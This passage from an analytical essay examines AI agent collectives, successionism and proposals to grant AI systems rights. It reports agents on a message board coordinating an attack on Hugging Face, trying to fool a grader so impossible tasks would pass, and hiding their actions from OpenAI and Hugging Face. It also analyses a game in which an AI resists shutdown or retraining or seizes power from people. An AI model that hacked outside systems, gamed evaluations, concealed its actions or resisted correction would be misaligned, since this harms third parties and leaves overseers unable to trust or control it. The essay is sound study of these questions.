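How often this happens depends on how much the members differ. If three members each answered P and Q by tossing a coin, six of the 64 equally likely sets of answers would produce the dilemma, or about 9%. In a very large group the figure would approach 25%. Exact copies that had seen the same evidence would never produce it, since they would all vote the same way. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, so their disagreements would have come mostly from their different tasks, budgets and experiences.

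The agents on the board rarely did anything like voting, and nobody has found a discursive dilemma in their messages. But they had other ways to reach a position that few of them held. An agent that gives the others 40 seconds to object may take their silence for agreement when they haven't read the message. Agents that continue because their peers are doing so may each have doubts that the others never see.

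### A causal definition of collective agency

List and Pettit ask about a group's beliefs and goals, so applying their account to a chaotic message board takes a lot of interpretation. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a test based on behaviour, in which a group is a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. This extends to groups the method Dennett used for predicting a chess computer.

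The prediction also has to hold up when something changes. An observer builds one detailed model of all the members and one simple model that treats the group as a single agent. Call a change to the members λ, and let ω(λ) be the matching change to the single agent. The simple model is a good one if

group behaviour after λ = single agent's behaviour after ω(λ)

for every change of interest. In practice, the match can be approximate.

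A common type of learning system shows how a whole can have a goal that its parts lack. One part, the actor, chooses actions that the other part, the critic, will rate highly. The critic is trained only to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at reward, but together they behave like one agent that does.

Jørgensen and colleagues tried their definition on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

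aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from person to person. Citizens thus gain from some pollution at home but dislike a high world total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form.

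Suppose two countries each have the utility 12q − q² − Q², where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total. Each does best by choosing q = 6 − Q, so both choose 2 and the total is 4. If a tax cuts the first country's 12 to 6, its best choice becomes 3 − Q, so it chooses 0 and the second country chooses 3. Someone who treats the countries as agents will therefore predict that taxing only the first makes the second pollute more.

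In the simulation, the accuracy of such predictions depended heavily on how the countries voted. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the change.

| Voting method | Error, countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that encourage honest voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| The median citizen's choice | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
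| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Talking about what a country wants therefore makes sense under the first two methods but not the third. The researchers prioritised simplicity over realism and offer the simulation only as a proof of concept.

The same approach suggests testing the message board by telling its agents that no grader would read their records. If the board behaved like one agent that wanted its members to pass, the agents would hand in their answers and drop the other projects. If coordinators kept issuing assignments and agents kept accepting them, the single-agent model would have failed. No one has reported trying this, and OpenAI says it has deactivated the main model and closed it to researchers.

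This definition is easier to satisfy than List and Pettit's. Jørgensen and colleagues say people might regard a shoal of fish avoiding a predator as a collective agent, although no member can state the shoal's beliefs. The weaker definition may be more useful for safety, because a group that reliably pursues a harmful goal is dangerous whether or not it has settled opinions.

### What happens in controlled experiments

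The July incident wasn't an experiment, so it can't show which conditions the group needed. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested something simpler in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They put language models in groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Each model in a pair had to pick a name, such as a letter, from the same list, and both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. The researchers gave each model a record of only its own recent rounds and didn't tell it that it belonged to a group.

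Two models picking at random from ten letters would match a tenth of the time, yet whole groups settled on a single letter without a leader or a vote. The groups also showed a collective bias, settling on some letters more often than others even when the models showed no preference between them when tested individually.

These models earned points for matching, so it is not surprising that they learned to do it. The agents in July had no such reward, and their conventions covered far more than the choice of a letter. Grinbaum cites other experiments in which a language model's judgement shifted towards that of a majority, or of agents that seemed more competent. This tendency may help explain why so few agents held out once the attack was under way.

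Wijk and colleagues think the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments were impossible for a lone agent because the results arrived only after its run had ended. But in the period the researchers studied, the group never found the general method of fooling the grader that it was looking for, and a single agent that had handed in its answer on the first evening would have done better than the group.

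A larger group helps most when its members make different mistakes. If 101 agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time, the same as one agent, when they all make the same errors. The agents on the board had taken their belief in a strict grader from the same research paper, so their number gave little protection against that mistake.

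### Do human words show human goals?

The agents' vocabulary makes them seem familiar. They wrote about commitments, vetoes, teams, owners and sacrifice, and they apologised when one of their tests set off a false alarm. Grinbaum points out that they learned these words from human writing. He thinks it is new for them to use the words to organise themselves, rather than only read about people doing so.

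These words sometimes changed what agents did. One agent considered emailing a stranger for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as unwanted and manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. When an agent told KAM1196A to honour its commitment, it was claiming the kind of standing that Gilbert says joint commitment creates. The agents may only have been imitating people who keep promises, and their written reasoning may not reveal what caused their behaviour. Even so, imitation can hold a group together if it reliably changes what others do.

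AI agents can share these practices with people without sharing people's goals. Pirate crews elected captains, signed written agreements and compensated injured men, but they still robbed merchant ships. Similarly, agents can use a veto to protect a stranger from an email or to protect a cheating project from interference.

The agents mostly had the same kind of self-directed goal, "that my task passes". They could all succeed, which made it easy for them to help one another. Many also took on joint goals, such as finding out how the grader worked. They shared much less with OpenAI, which wanted to measure how well they could hack, while the agents wanted a passing score. Solving a task would satisfy both, but an agent with an impossible task could pass only by spoiling the measurement.

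### Was this collective one with humanity?

The agents and the people at OpenAI did not form a single group agent. OpenAI supplied the tasks and the computers, but it had no part in the decisions made on the board and had meant to prevent the agents from talking at all. A company has ways to hear and settle its staff's objections to its plans. The agents could raise objections with one another on the board, but people had no say there.

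The case for a common moral community is a little better. Some agents considered outsiders' interests, as with the veto on the email. Because of the ethical risk, one held back from a step that could have disrupted Hugging Face's machines, although it continued with the rest of the attack. But members of a moral community who can answer for their actions owe explanations to everyone they affect. These agents explained themselves to one another and asked one another for permission, but didn't tell the people at Hugging Face or OpenAI what they were doing. If people owe such agents anything, it would have to be on other grounds, such as a capacity to suffer, and the transcripts don't show whether the agents have one.

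The group's best claim to be part of humanity is kinship. No human belonged to the group, but the agents' words, and perhaps their sense that a promise should count for something, came from human writing. This kinship is compatible with everything the agents did to Hugging Face.

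## The claim that AI systems would be humanity's descendants

Some people think kinship between humanity and AI systems matters a great deal. If AI systems get their words, habits and ideas from people, they may be humanity's children in much the way that people are their parents' children. A future run by machines would then be a continuation of the human family.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this idea its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He argues that our ancestors inherited nearly everything through their genes, but people now also depend on a huge body of knowledge kept in brains, libraries and computers. This culture still needs people to sustain it, but once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, the culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will be "out of a job". Moravec expects these "artificial progeny" to take humanity's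 place, but he does not consider this oblivion. In a 1995 interview recorded by Elon University, he called robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more make us extinct than children make their parents' generation extinct.

### Hanson's case for literal descent

The economist Robin Hanson says in his August 2023 Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, that future AI systems with human-level ability are "literally our descendants". He thinks people who fear AI apply a double standard.

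Hanson uses "genes" for whatever in a person shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he says that for at least the last ten thousand years most human ones have been in culture. A boy who learns carpentry from an unrelated neighbour has inherited something from him. Developers want AI systems that can live among people, so they are giving them human tendencies such as friendship, inquiry and respect for law. When these systems help to build the next ones, they will usually pass on the same tendencies.

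Hanson's *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* gives a more general definition, in which a thing's descendants are later things that it causes, that resemble it, and that tend to cause more of the same. By this definition, a kicked pebble that knocks another pebble in the same direction has a descendant, and so does a novelist whose book inspires similar novels. Hanson grants that a line of pebbles is worth very little because it carries few features and soon stops. He thinks the descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit more from us, need our help most, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AI systems will do well by this standard.

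Some research supports his premise about culture. Nautilus' *Has culture overtaken genes in human evolution* describes the researchers Waring and Wood's argument that culture accumulates useful solutions faster than genes do. Eyeglasses let people with poor sight thrive, and fertility treatment lets others pass on their genes. But in both examples culture helps human bodies rather than replacing them.

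A commenter on Hanson's post objected that few evolutionary biologists would accept his use of "descendant". But the word doesn't matter much, because if pebbles can have descendants, being a descendant doesn't show that an AI system is a good one. For that, Hanson has to rely on his four marks of a good descendant. An AI system that killed people's grandchildren would do badly by those marks, since it would have harmed other descendants about as much as possible.

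Hanson bases his practical advice on his expectation that anything that evolved will be wary of rivals who live at the same time, even similar ones, and indulgent towards its descendants, even strange ones. He thinks people who fear AI are treating their own descendants as rivals. He compares them to someone who wants to ban space travel because settlers might one day outnumber and kill the people on Earth. Nobody lives in space yet, so there is no rival group to oppose, only different kinds of possible descendants.

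But a descendant can also be a rival. Henry II of England put down a rebellion by three of his own sons. Hanson accepts that once Earth people and space people both exist, it might make sense for each group to take its own side, and the same would apply to people and AI systems.

His argument also doesn't explain why AI systems would be generous to people. If they are humanity's children, evolution might explain why people would be generous to them, because natural selection favours parents who look after the young that carry their genes forward. But selection for looking after parents who will have no more children is much weaker.

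People also don't have to want what natural selection favours. Hanson calls it a "huge evolutionary mistake" to fight one's descendants for being strange. Contraception is a mistake in the same sense, but couples use it anyway. Another commenter on his post said he hadn't explained why anyone should care about having AI descendants. People care about their grandchildren because of instinct and tradition, and calling AI systems "descendants" doesn't make people feel the same way about them.

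### Would human descendants be any less strange?

Hanson's charge of a double standard is stronger, because people a thousand years from now may also have values that shock us. A devout villager from 1300 would probably be appalled by a modern city, but few people today think she should have been able to prevent it.

One difference between human descendants and AI systems is how quickly each generation replaces the last. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation keeps 95% of the previous one's values, that a human generation lasts 25 years, and that developers replace AI systems every six months. If each generation keeps a share k, the share left after n generations is kⁿ.

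| | Generations in a century | Left if each keeps 95% | Left if each keeps 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 81% | 99.6% |
| AI systems | 200 | 0.0035% | 82% |

For their values to change no faster than people's do, AI systems would have to lose about one-fiftieth as much in each generation. Slow change also gives people a chance to respond. A grandmother can argue with her grandson about marriage, and sometimes he persuades her, but she can't do this with two hundred generations of machines.

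AI systems might lose far less of their values between generations, however, because software can copy itself exactly, whereas parents can't copy their values into a child. A machine civilisation that wanted to keep its values might change less in a million years than Europe has since 1300. A lot depends on whether the machines gain anything by changing.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec expected voters to build laws into robot companies on Earth and to live on the taxes, as if in a long retirement. Companies that ended up on their own in space would rarely face situations that those laws covered, and the laws would matter less as the machines redesigned themselves. Each machine might keep a "constitution" of basic principles that it seldom altered. But some constitutions would spread better than others, so the constitutions would also evolve in the long run.

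Moravec hoped that the machines would stay decent, since anyone who lives for ever needs a good reputation. In the same essay, he predicted that those who failed to keep up with their neighbours would probably be eaten, and that this might be the routine fate of people who stayed too long on Earth. Five years later, in *Robot* (1999), he wrote that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values". That could be true of the machines people build without being true of what those machines eventually become.

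### The people who welcome replacement

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. According to the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Page also thinks that things will almost certainly go well if people set digital minds free. In 2015, Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing with him. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, says that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it.

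Supporters of this view, called successionism, now hold meetings about it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes one in New York in September 2025, which the market researcher Dan Faggella organised to discuss what a "Worthy Successor" to humanity would be like. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it? A researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that he could accept human extinction because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

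Vox calls the view highly influential and says that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the meeting. This is weak evidence of how many people share the view, since people also attend such meetings out of curiosity, and the reporter was allowed to name only the keynote speakers. Vox adds that the average person would probably find the group's answers repugnant.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is harder to classify. He wrote in 2017 that people would be the first species to design their own descendants, and that they could either merge with digital intelligence or fade away. In May 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them". Torres doubts that the company's work will turn out that way.

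*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionist ideas spread because they relieve distress. People who find the risks of AI painful to think about can tell themselves that humanity's replacement would be heroic, or at least unavoidable. This may well explain some of the appeal, but it doesn't show that successionists are wrong, since people who hope that humans will always be in charge also have a motive to believe what comforts them.

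### Three claims in one

Calling AI systems our "mind children" combines three claims: that they would be our heirs, that they would carry our values, and that it would be acceptable for them to replace us. Either of the first two can be true without the other, and both can be true without the third. For example, a judge's son who becomes a gangster is still her heir, though he rejects her values. A stranger who reads her judgments and devotes his life to the law carries on her values without being her heir. Even a daughter who has all the judge's talents and ideals isn't entitled to take over her mother's house while her mother is living in it.

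In his remark about a new generation of children, Moravec moves directly from the claim that AI systems would be our heirs to the claim that they would replace us. Parents accept that their children will outlive them because they know they will die anyway and because their children don't cause their deaths. If each generation killed its parents on turning thirty, nobody would find it natural. Torres makes a different criticism, that replacing people with AI would be like replacing one generation with the next only if people and language models were fundamentally the same sort of thing.

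Disputes about extinction also often mix up these claims. An article in Salon (2023) distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from "final" extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. Moravec's future would involve terminal but not final extinction. Someone who says it wouldn't be "our extinction" may only mean that we would have successors.

### What an heir would have to inherit

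Hanson says that AI systems are inheriting "pretty much everything about our culture that they are capable of inheriting". This leaves open how much they can inherit. A language model is trained on thousands of descriptions of grief but has never lost anybody, and people pass on a great deal that they don't write down. Companies then choose which parts of the culture to encourage in their models. The values that Claude models most often express, such as helpfulness and professionalism, are only a small part of what people might hope to pass on to their descendants.

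An heir doesn't have to inherit everything. A child gets half of each parent's genes, and after ten generations the average share from any one ancestor is 1 in 1,024. But people that far in the future will presumably still get hungry, fall in love and bury their dead, because nearly all humans have the genes behind such things. An AI system might know every love poem ever written and still do none of these things. Partial inheritance is therefore a poor objection to calling AI systems our heirs, but a good reason to doubt that they would share our values.

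Another reply from a commenter on Hanson's post is that people don't care much about descendants as such. They love particular people, and they care about humanity because of what people have in common, including the capacity for human experience. A sperm donor may never think about his twenty descendants, while an adoptive mother loves a child who has none of her genes. Adoption also supports Hanson a little, since it shows that love needn't follow biology, and some people might come to love an AI system. But they would love it because of what it meant to them, not because of where it came from.

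In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander compares two stories to find which differences matter most in making a successor worth having. In the optimistic one, AI systems settle the galaxy, have their own art, science and political squabbles, and remember people fondly. In the pessimistic one, a paperclip maximiser destroys everything, including all records of human history.

- Consciousness comes first. Alexander thinks that losing it from the universe for ever might be a total loss. Anything clever enough to outcompete people may turn out to be conscious, but consciousness may also belong to only a few kinds of useful information processing.
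- He would be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. There are millions of running copies of a model like GPT, but he isn't sure whether many of them working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind.
- He also wants art, philosophy and curiosity to survive. Any capable agent will study physics because physics is useful. Music may be a side effect of how human brains happen to work, and hard optimisation for some other goal could remove it.

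An AI system could inherit our whole culture and still fail every one of these tests. It could store all of Bach's music without anyone enjoying it. The researcher at the New York meeting would then be wrong to say that the human spirit lived on, just as it would be wrong to say so of a library after everyone had died.

These tests do not refute successionism, because Faggella also cares about consciousness and presumably wants a successor that would pass them. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that anyone who says what makes humans valuable has to admit that something else might have more of it. The commenter thinks it is too early to rule out every form of succession.

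If something has more of what makes humanity valuable, it doesn't follow that people should make way for it. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out that people can respect the Great Sphinx of Giza and want to keep it without wanting more Sphinxes. They would also refuse to let anyone demolish it to make room for a finer statue. Valuing something is often a reason to look after that particular thing. A father, for example, wouldn't swap his child for a happier one.

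Alexander has a similar reaction even to successors who would pass all his tests. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and are presumably conscious individuals with their own hopes. He bets that even Page would want to stop them. Alexander doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to oppose being wiped out by English colonists. He says people have rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't happen by force.

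This moves the dispute from what the successor is like to how it takes over. In a peaceful version, people might choose over several centuries to have fewer children and leave more to the machines. Alexander's objection about rights wouldn't apply to that, though many people would still be sad about it.

### Who are "we"?

All these arguments assume that readers know whom "we" and "our" include. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks whether an AI system could be one of us. The answer depends on what sort of thing a person is, and it affects what counts as our extinction.

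Animalists think that each of us is a human organism. In their view, a man in a permanent coma who has lost all memory and awareness still exists, because his body remains organised and working. They disagree about whether a person stops existing at death or goes on existing for a while as a dead organism.

The psychological approach is that we are minds or selves, so the man in the coma has gone, although his body is alive. Supporters often appeal to brain transplants. If surgeons moved Ana's brain into Ben's body, and the patient woke up with Ana's memories and plans, most people would say that Ana had a new body, not that Ben had a new brain. Supporters disagree about what holds a mind together over time, which might be memory, character, intentions or consciousness, and about how much of it must last from one day to the next.

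Each view leads to a different entry requirement for AI systems.

| What we are | What an AI system would need to be one of us |
|---|---|
| Organisms of the species *Homo sapiens* | No machine could qualify |
| Organisms of our species or a suitably related one | It would have to be a living thing with the right ancestry |
| Minds that can exist only in living tissue | Consciousness, and the kind of tissue that supports it |
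| Minds that could exist in any suitable hardware | Consciousness, and whatever memories, plans and character hold a mind together |

The AI systems people usually argue about could meet only the requirement in the last row. Sauchelli says that systems that met this requirement might count as our exceptionally gifted brethren. If a plague killed every biological human and these systems survived, "we" would not have died out.

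Whether we are minds or organisms also matters to people who hope to become machines. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told his guests they belonged to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead. If we are minds that can run on a computer, he may be right that they would survive. If we are organisms, an upload would be at best a very good likeness, and the person would still die.

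Sauchelli describes a case that makes animalism hard to accept. The environment becomes so harsh that people gradually replace their bodies with artificial parts, keeping only the upper brain or the nervous system. An animalist has to say that humanity died out during these operations, even though the patients all remember their lives before them. Many people who worry about extinction wouldn't agree.

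### Admitting descendants and keeping out machines

Writers on existential risk (the risk of losing humanity's future) have mostly tried not to tie "humanity" to one species. *Are existential risks just about humanity* collects several of their definitions. Toby Ord says that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. He concentrates on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. Bostrom writes of "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he sees no reason to suppose that a biological species is what we should value.

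Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, agrees that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. If people evolved into another species, that would not in itself be a cause for concern. The same could be true if AI systems took over, as long as they had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make humans special. She allows that even AI systems without feelings might be acceptable successors if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

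These definitions have to include the descendants people want and exclude the machines they fear. Sauchelli considers this difficult, and the table shows why by applying several simple tests to awkward cases. It assumes that computers can be conscious and that machines can count as life.

| Test for being one of us | Human tyrant | People evolved into a new species | Uploaded person | Hostile, conscious AI system | Friendly alien |
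|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Is an organism of our species or a related one | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Has a conscious mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is intelligent life from Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wants people to do well | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes |

No single test admits the first three and excludes the other two. A combined test could do this by admitting every organism related to our species and every mind that continues from such an organism's mind. But it would also exclude a kind, conscious AI system that people built from scratch, which is the sort of successor Moravec and Faggella have in mind.

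Ord's phrase "moral agents" is better than most. It would exclude a paperclip maximiser that understood ethics perfectly but was never moved by it, because the maximiser would not respond to moral reasons. Something like a Babyeater is a harder case, because it is moved by what it calls good, and people would have to decide whether its reasons for eating children were moral ones.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for "desirable" development. A machine that turned the Earth into paperclips wouldn't meet the first condition, because the machine would itself be intelligent and from Earth. It would meet the second only because that outcome isn't considered desirable. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* notes that this makes the definition depend on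 values, whereas anyone can check whether a species has died out.

Greaves also moves on from extinction to definitions based on how much value an event destroys. This seems the better approach, because we can't decide which successors are dangerous by defining "humanity". If one nation killed everybody else on Earth, humanity would survive, but the killing would still be an atrocity. Similarly, as Sauchelli accepts, the violent destruction of our species could be a catastrophe even if the surviving AI systems were part of humanity.

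### Humanity as a sum or as a whole

Sauchelli uses "we" to mean the sum of me and each of you, not a separate social object with its own structure, and says that other choices wouldn't change the paper's main points much. That is probably right for a single AI system, but the choice matters more for a machine collective.

If humanity is the sum of its members, each member of the machine collective has to qualify separately. How they are organised is irrelevant, as is any group agent they form, but their number would matter. If each copy of a conscious AI system counted as one of us, and there were ten copies for every person, people would make up only about 9% of humanity.

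Finneron-Burns gives several reasons to think that humanity is more than the sum of its members. Ord writes that human cooperation creates "something greater than ourselves", which could last even if every person alive were replaced by someone new. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which survives the death of each tree as long as others grow. She also discusses a scenario from the philosopher Johann Frick in which people still exist, but every generation starts from nothing, unaware that anyone lived before. In this scenario the species survives, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

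AI systems that have kept our libraries, argue about our history and regard themselves as continuing it may have a better claim to be humanity than Frick's people do, if humanity is a tradition that members hand on to one another. If humanity is instead a sum of human organisms, Frick's people are humanity and the machines are not.

A structured whole can also take in new parts whether or not each would qualify alone. A city, for example, can absorb a nearby town along with its schools and debts. A machine collective might join humanity in this way if it took part in human institutions, answered to them and helped pass them on. The message board of July 2026 did none of this. It had its own rules and roles, and no human had a say in them.

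But the same idea means that humanity could outlast all humans. If a court replaced each retiring judge with an AI system trained by the judges still sitting, it would have no human judges after forty years, though it would never have closed and its precedents would still hold. If every institution did the same, a whole with humanity's structure would continue, but its founders would not have called any of its members a person. Finneron-Burns accepts that if humanity means human abilities and achievements, it could continue without any humans. She prefers a definition that also requires human bodies, because it may matter to us that those who continue are human. Sauchelli is unconvinced and would want a stronger reason to care about that kind of kinship.

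Another problem is that if belonging to humanity meant taking part in a shared structure, a hermit would belong less than a banker, and a people on a remote island with no outside contact might not belong at all. Those conclusions can't be right, so the idea of a structured whole is a bad guide to who is human now, though it may help us decide what we would want to survive.

### A tyrant and a friendly alien

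A dictator who starves a province to stay in power counts as one of us by every test in the table except wanting people to do well. An alien doctor who crosses space to cure malaria passes only that test and the test of having a conscious mind, even though the doctor, unlike the dictator, wants what the people of the province want.

An AI system could be our descendant, or even one of us, and still be a tyrant. It could also be like the alien doctor, who doesn't claim to be human but fully intends to help. People who say that AI systems are our children have offered evidence about the systems' origins, but deciding how much power to give the systems requires evidence about their goals.

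How people should treat AI systems is a separate question from whether those systems are part of humanity. Sauchelli doubts that present systems are some of us, mainly because it is unclear whether a digital system can have the kind of consciousness that makes us who we are. But Sauchelli thinks people might still have duties to AI systems, just as they recognise duties to some animals without considering them part of humanity.

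## The proposal to give AI systems rights and trade with them

People don't have to decide whether AI systems are family, or what they ultimately want, to live alongside them. Neighbours with nothing in common can get on well enough if they respect each other's property and pay for what they take. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could create this kind of peace between people and AI systems by giving systems that can carry out long-term plans of their own the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. They propose this to keep humans safe, not because they claim the systems would be conscious, and they point out that companies already have these rights.

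### Why both sides might strike first

Today, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it. A capable system would foresee this and try to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people could be shutting the system down or retraining it, while an attack by the system would be permanently taking away people's power.

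| | People attack | People leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI system leaves people alone | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

These are the payoffs of the two traders who could cheat each other, multiplied by 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

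The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein accept that a less pessimistic game might be more realistic, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also limit the model to AI systems of moderate power, since people can switch off a weak system and could do little about an overwhelmingly strong one.

Threats of punishment wouldn't help, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A right not to be shut down might help, but only if the payoffs are favourable. Suppose people still make the system work for them, but must treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it. It will obey, because fighting back is worth only 1,000, and people will get 3,500. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the system obedient. They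 would then get less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, so the arrangement would collapse. The system would also have reason to expect people to withdraw a right that only cost them money.

### From one fight to many trades

Salib and Goldstein propose that people and AI systems make small, ordinary contracts rather than a contract not to fight, which no court would be left to enforce after a successful attack. An AI system might design a vaccine, for example, in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, slightly more than a surprise attack. An attack would end the deals, so both sides do better to keep trading.

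Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade has this effect on people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But all these people had roughly similar abilities, so the findings are weak evidence about trade with a partner that is better at everything.

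The calculation also assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only up to a point. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each deal that trading will stop for good. The formula for the two traders then makes the whole series of deals worth

3/0.001 = 3,000

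An attack is worth 5,000, so they should attack, however long trade might last in principle. Trade is better only if the risk is below 0.06% per deal. With one deal a day, that limit comes to about 20% a year. With one deal a year, it is only 0.06% a year, so peace would already have to be almost perfectly safe.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, neither side wants to be the only one to hold back. Suppose lasting trade is worth T to each side, and the AI system thinks there is a probability q that people will keep the peace. It should keep the peace too if

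q > 1,000/(T − 4,000)

The system has to be more than 50% sure that people intend to trade when T is 6,000, but only 10% sure when T is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would help even if they didn't change what either side stood to gain, because granting them would publicly signal that people meant to trade.

Under the proposal, AI systems would not have some of the rights that people have. An AI system with a right to privacy could secretly develop new abilities. If it had a right to reproduce, it could copy itself until AI systems greatly outnumbered people. If it had a right to improve itself, it might become so strong that it no longer needed to trade.

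Other experts worry that giving AI systems any rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and that the law has ways to balance them. This seems right about the law, since police can use force against a gunman even though he has a right to life. The harder problem is convincing an AI system that people will use the switch only in emergencies.

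### What a person can sell to a better worker

Trade with AI systems requires people to have something to sell. They could sell land and raw materials for a while, but Salib and Goldstein accept that lasting peace through trade depends on human work remaining valuable to AI systems. They think it might, even if AI systems become better at every task, because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if he gives up less than others do by spending time on it.

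Suppose an AI system and a person can each make two goods, A and B.

| | A made in an hour | B made in an hour | What each B costs to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 100 | 1 A |
| Person | 1 | 4 | ¼ A |

The AI system is far better at making both, but to make one B it has to give up one A, while the person gives up only a quarter of an A. If they trade at half an A for each B, the person can spend an hour making 4 B and sell them for 2 A, twice what he could have made himself in that hour. The AI system gives up 2 A for the 4 B instead of the 4 A it would have given up to make them.

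An AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy than of time. If chips are scarce, it may still want to hire people, who don't need chips to stay alive. But people do need energy. If the energy that keeps the person alive for that hour would let the AI system make another 10 A, it would gain more by taking his energy (10 A) than by trading with him (2 A). Trade alone would then give it no reason to let him keep that energy.

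The person can't solve this by working for less. He won't sell 4 B for less than 1 A, because he could make 1 A for himself, so the AI system can save at most 3 A by trading with him. Even if it forced him to work for nothing, it would save only 4 A. Similarly, farm horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable system would instead build fusion reactors, so that chips became scarce and energy didn't. That could happen, but the system might then use its plentiful energy to make more chips until energy was scarce again. Their hope therefore depends on chips remaining scarcer than energy as the system grows.

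In the example, the AI system needs some other reason to leave the person alone, worth at least another 8 A an hour to it. People might be able to do it that much damage if it attacked them. Other AI systems might punish it, or it might fear that they would later treat it the way it treated the person. It might also want people to live, or refuse to take what belongs to someone else.

### Fear of being next

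In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes giving AI systems property rights but doesn't assume that they will need human workers. He argues that people could live off their land and shares, and that AI systems would leave these alone because each would fear that, if taking property became normal, its own might be taken next.

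In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Assadi compares people's position to Alaska's. Property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and divide it among themselves. He thinks they don't because everyone else would then worry about their own property and have less reason to work. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized almost all land and factories and, he says, industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, which may explain part of the drop.

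Fear of losing its own property could be enough to stop an AI system from helping to rob people. Suppose the system owns 100 units of property and would get 5 more as its share of everything people own. It should refuse to take part if doing so would raise its own risk of losing everything by more than five percentage points. This fear protects people best when they own little compared with AI systems, so they wouldn't have to keep up with the machines' growing wealth. But it protects them only if robbing people makes AI systems less safe from one another.

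Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, doubts that it would. AI systems could agree to rob only those who do no useful work, and the useful ones would feel safe. Assadi answers that today's useful system will be obsolete one day, and will then want its savings to be secure. This is a good answer if AI keeps improving and old systems can't upgrade themselves. Filan expects them to be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they would have much less to fear from such a rule.

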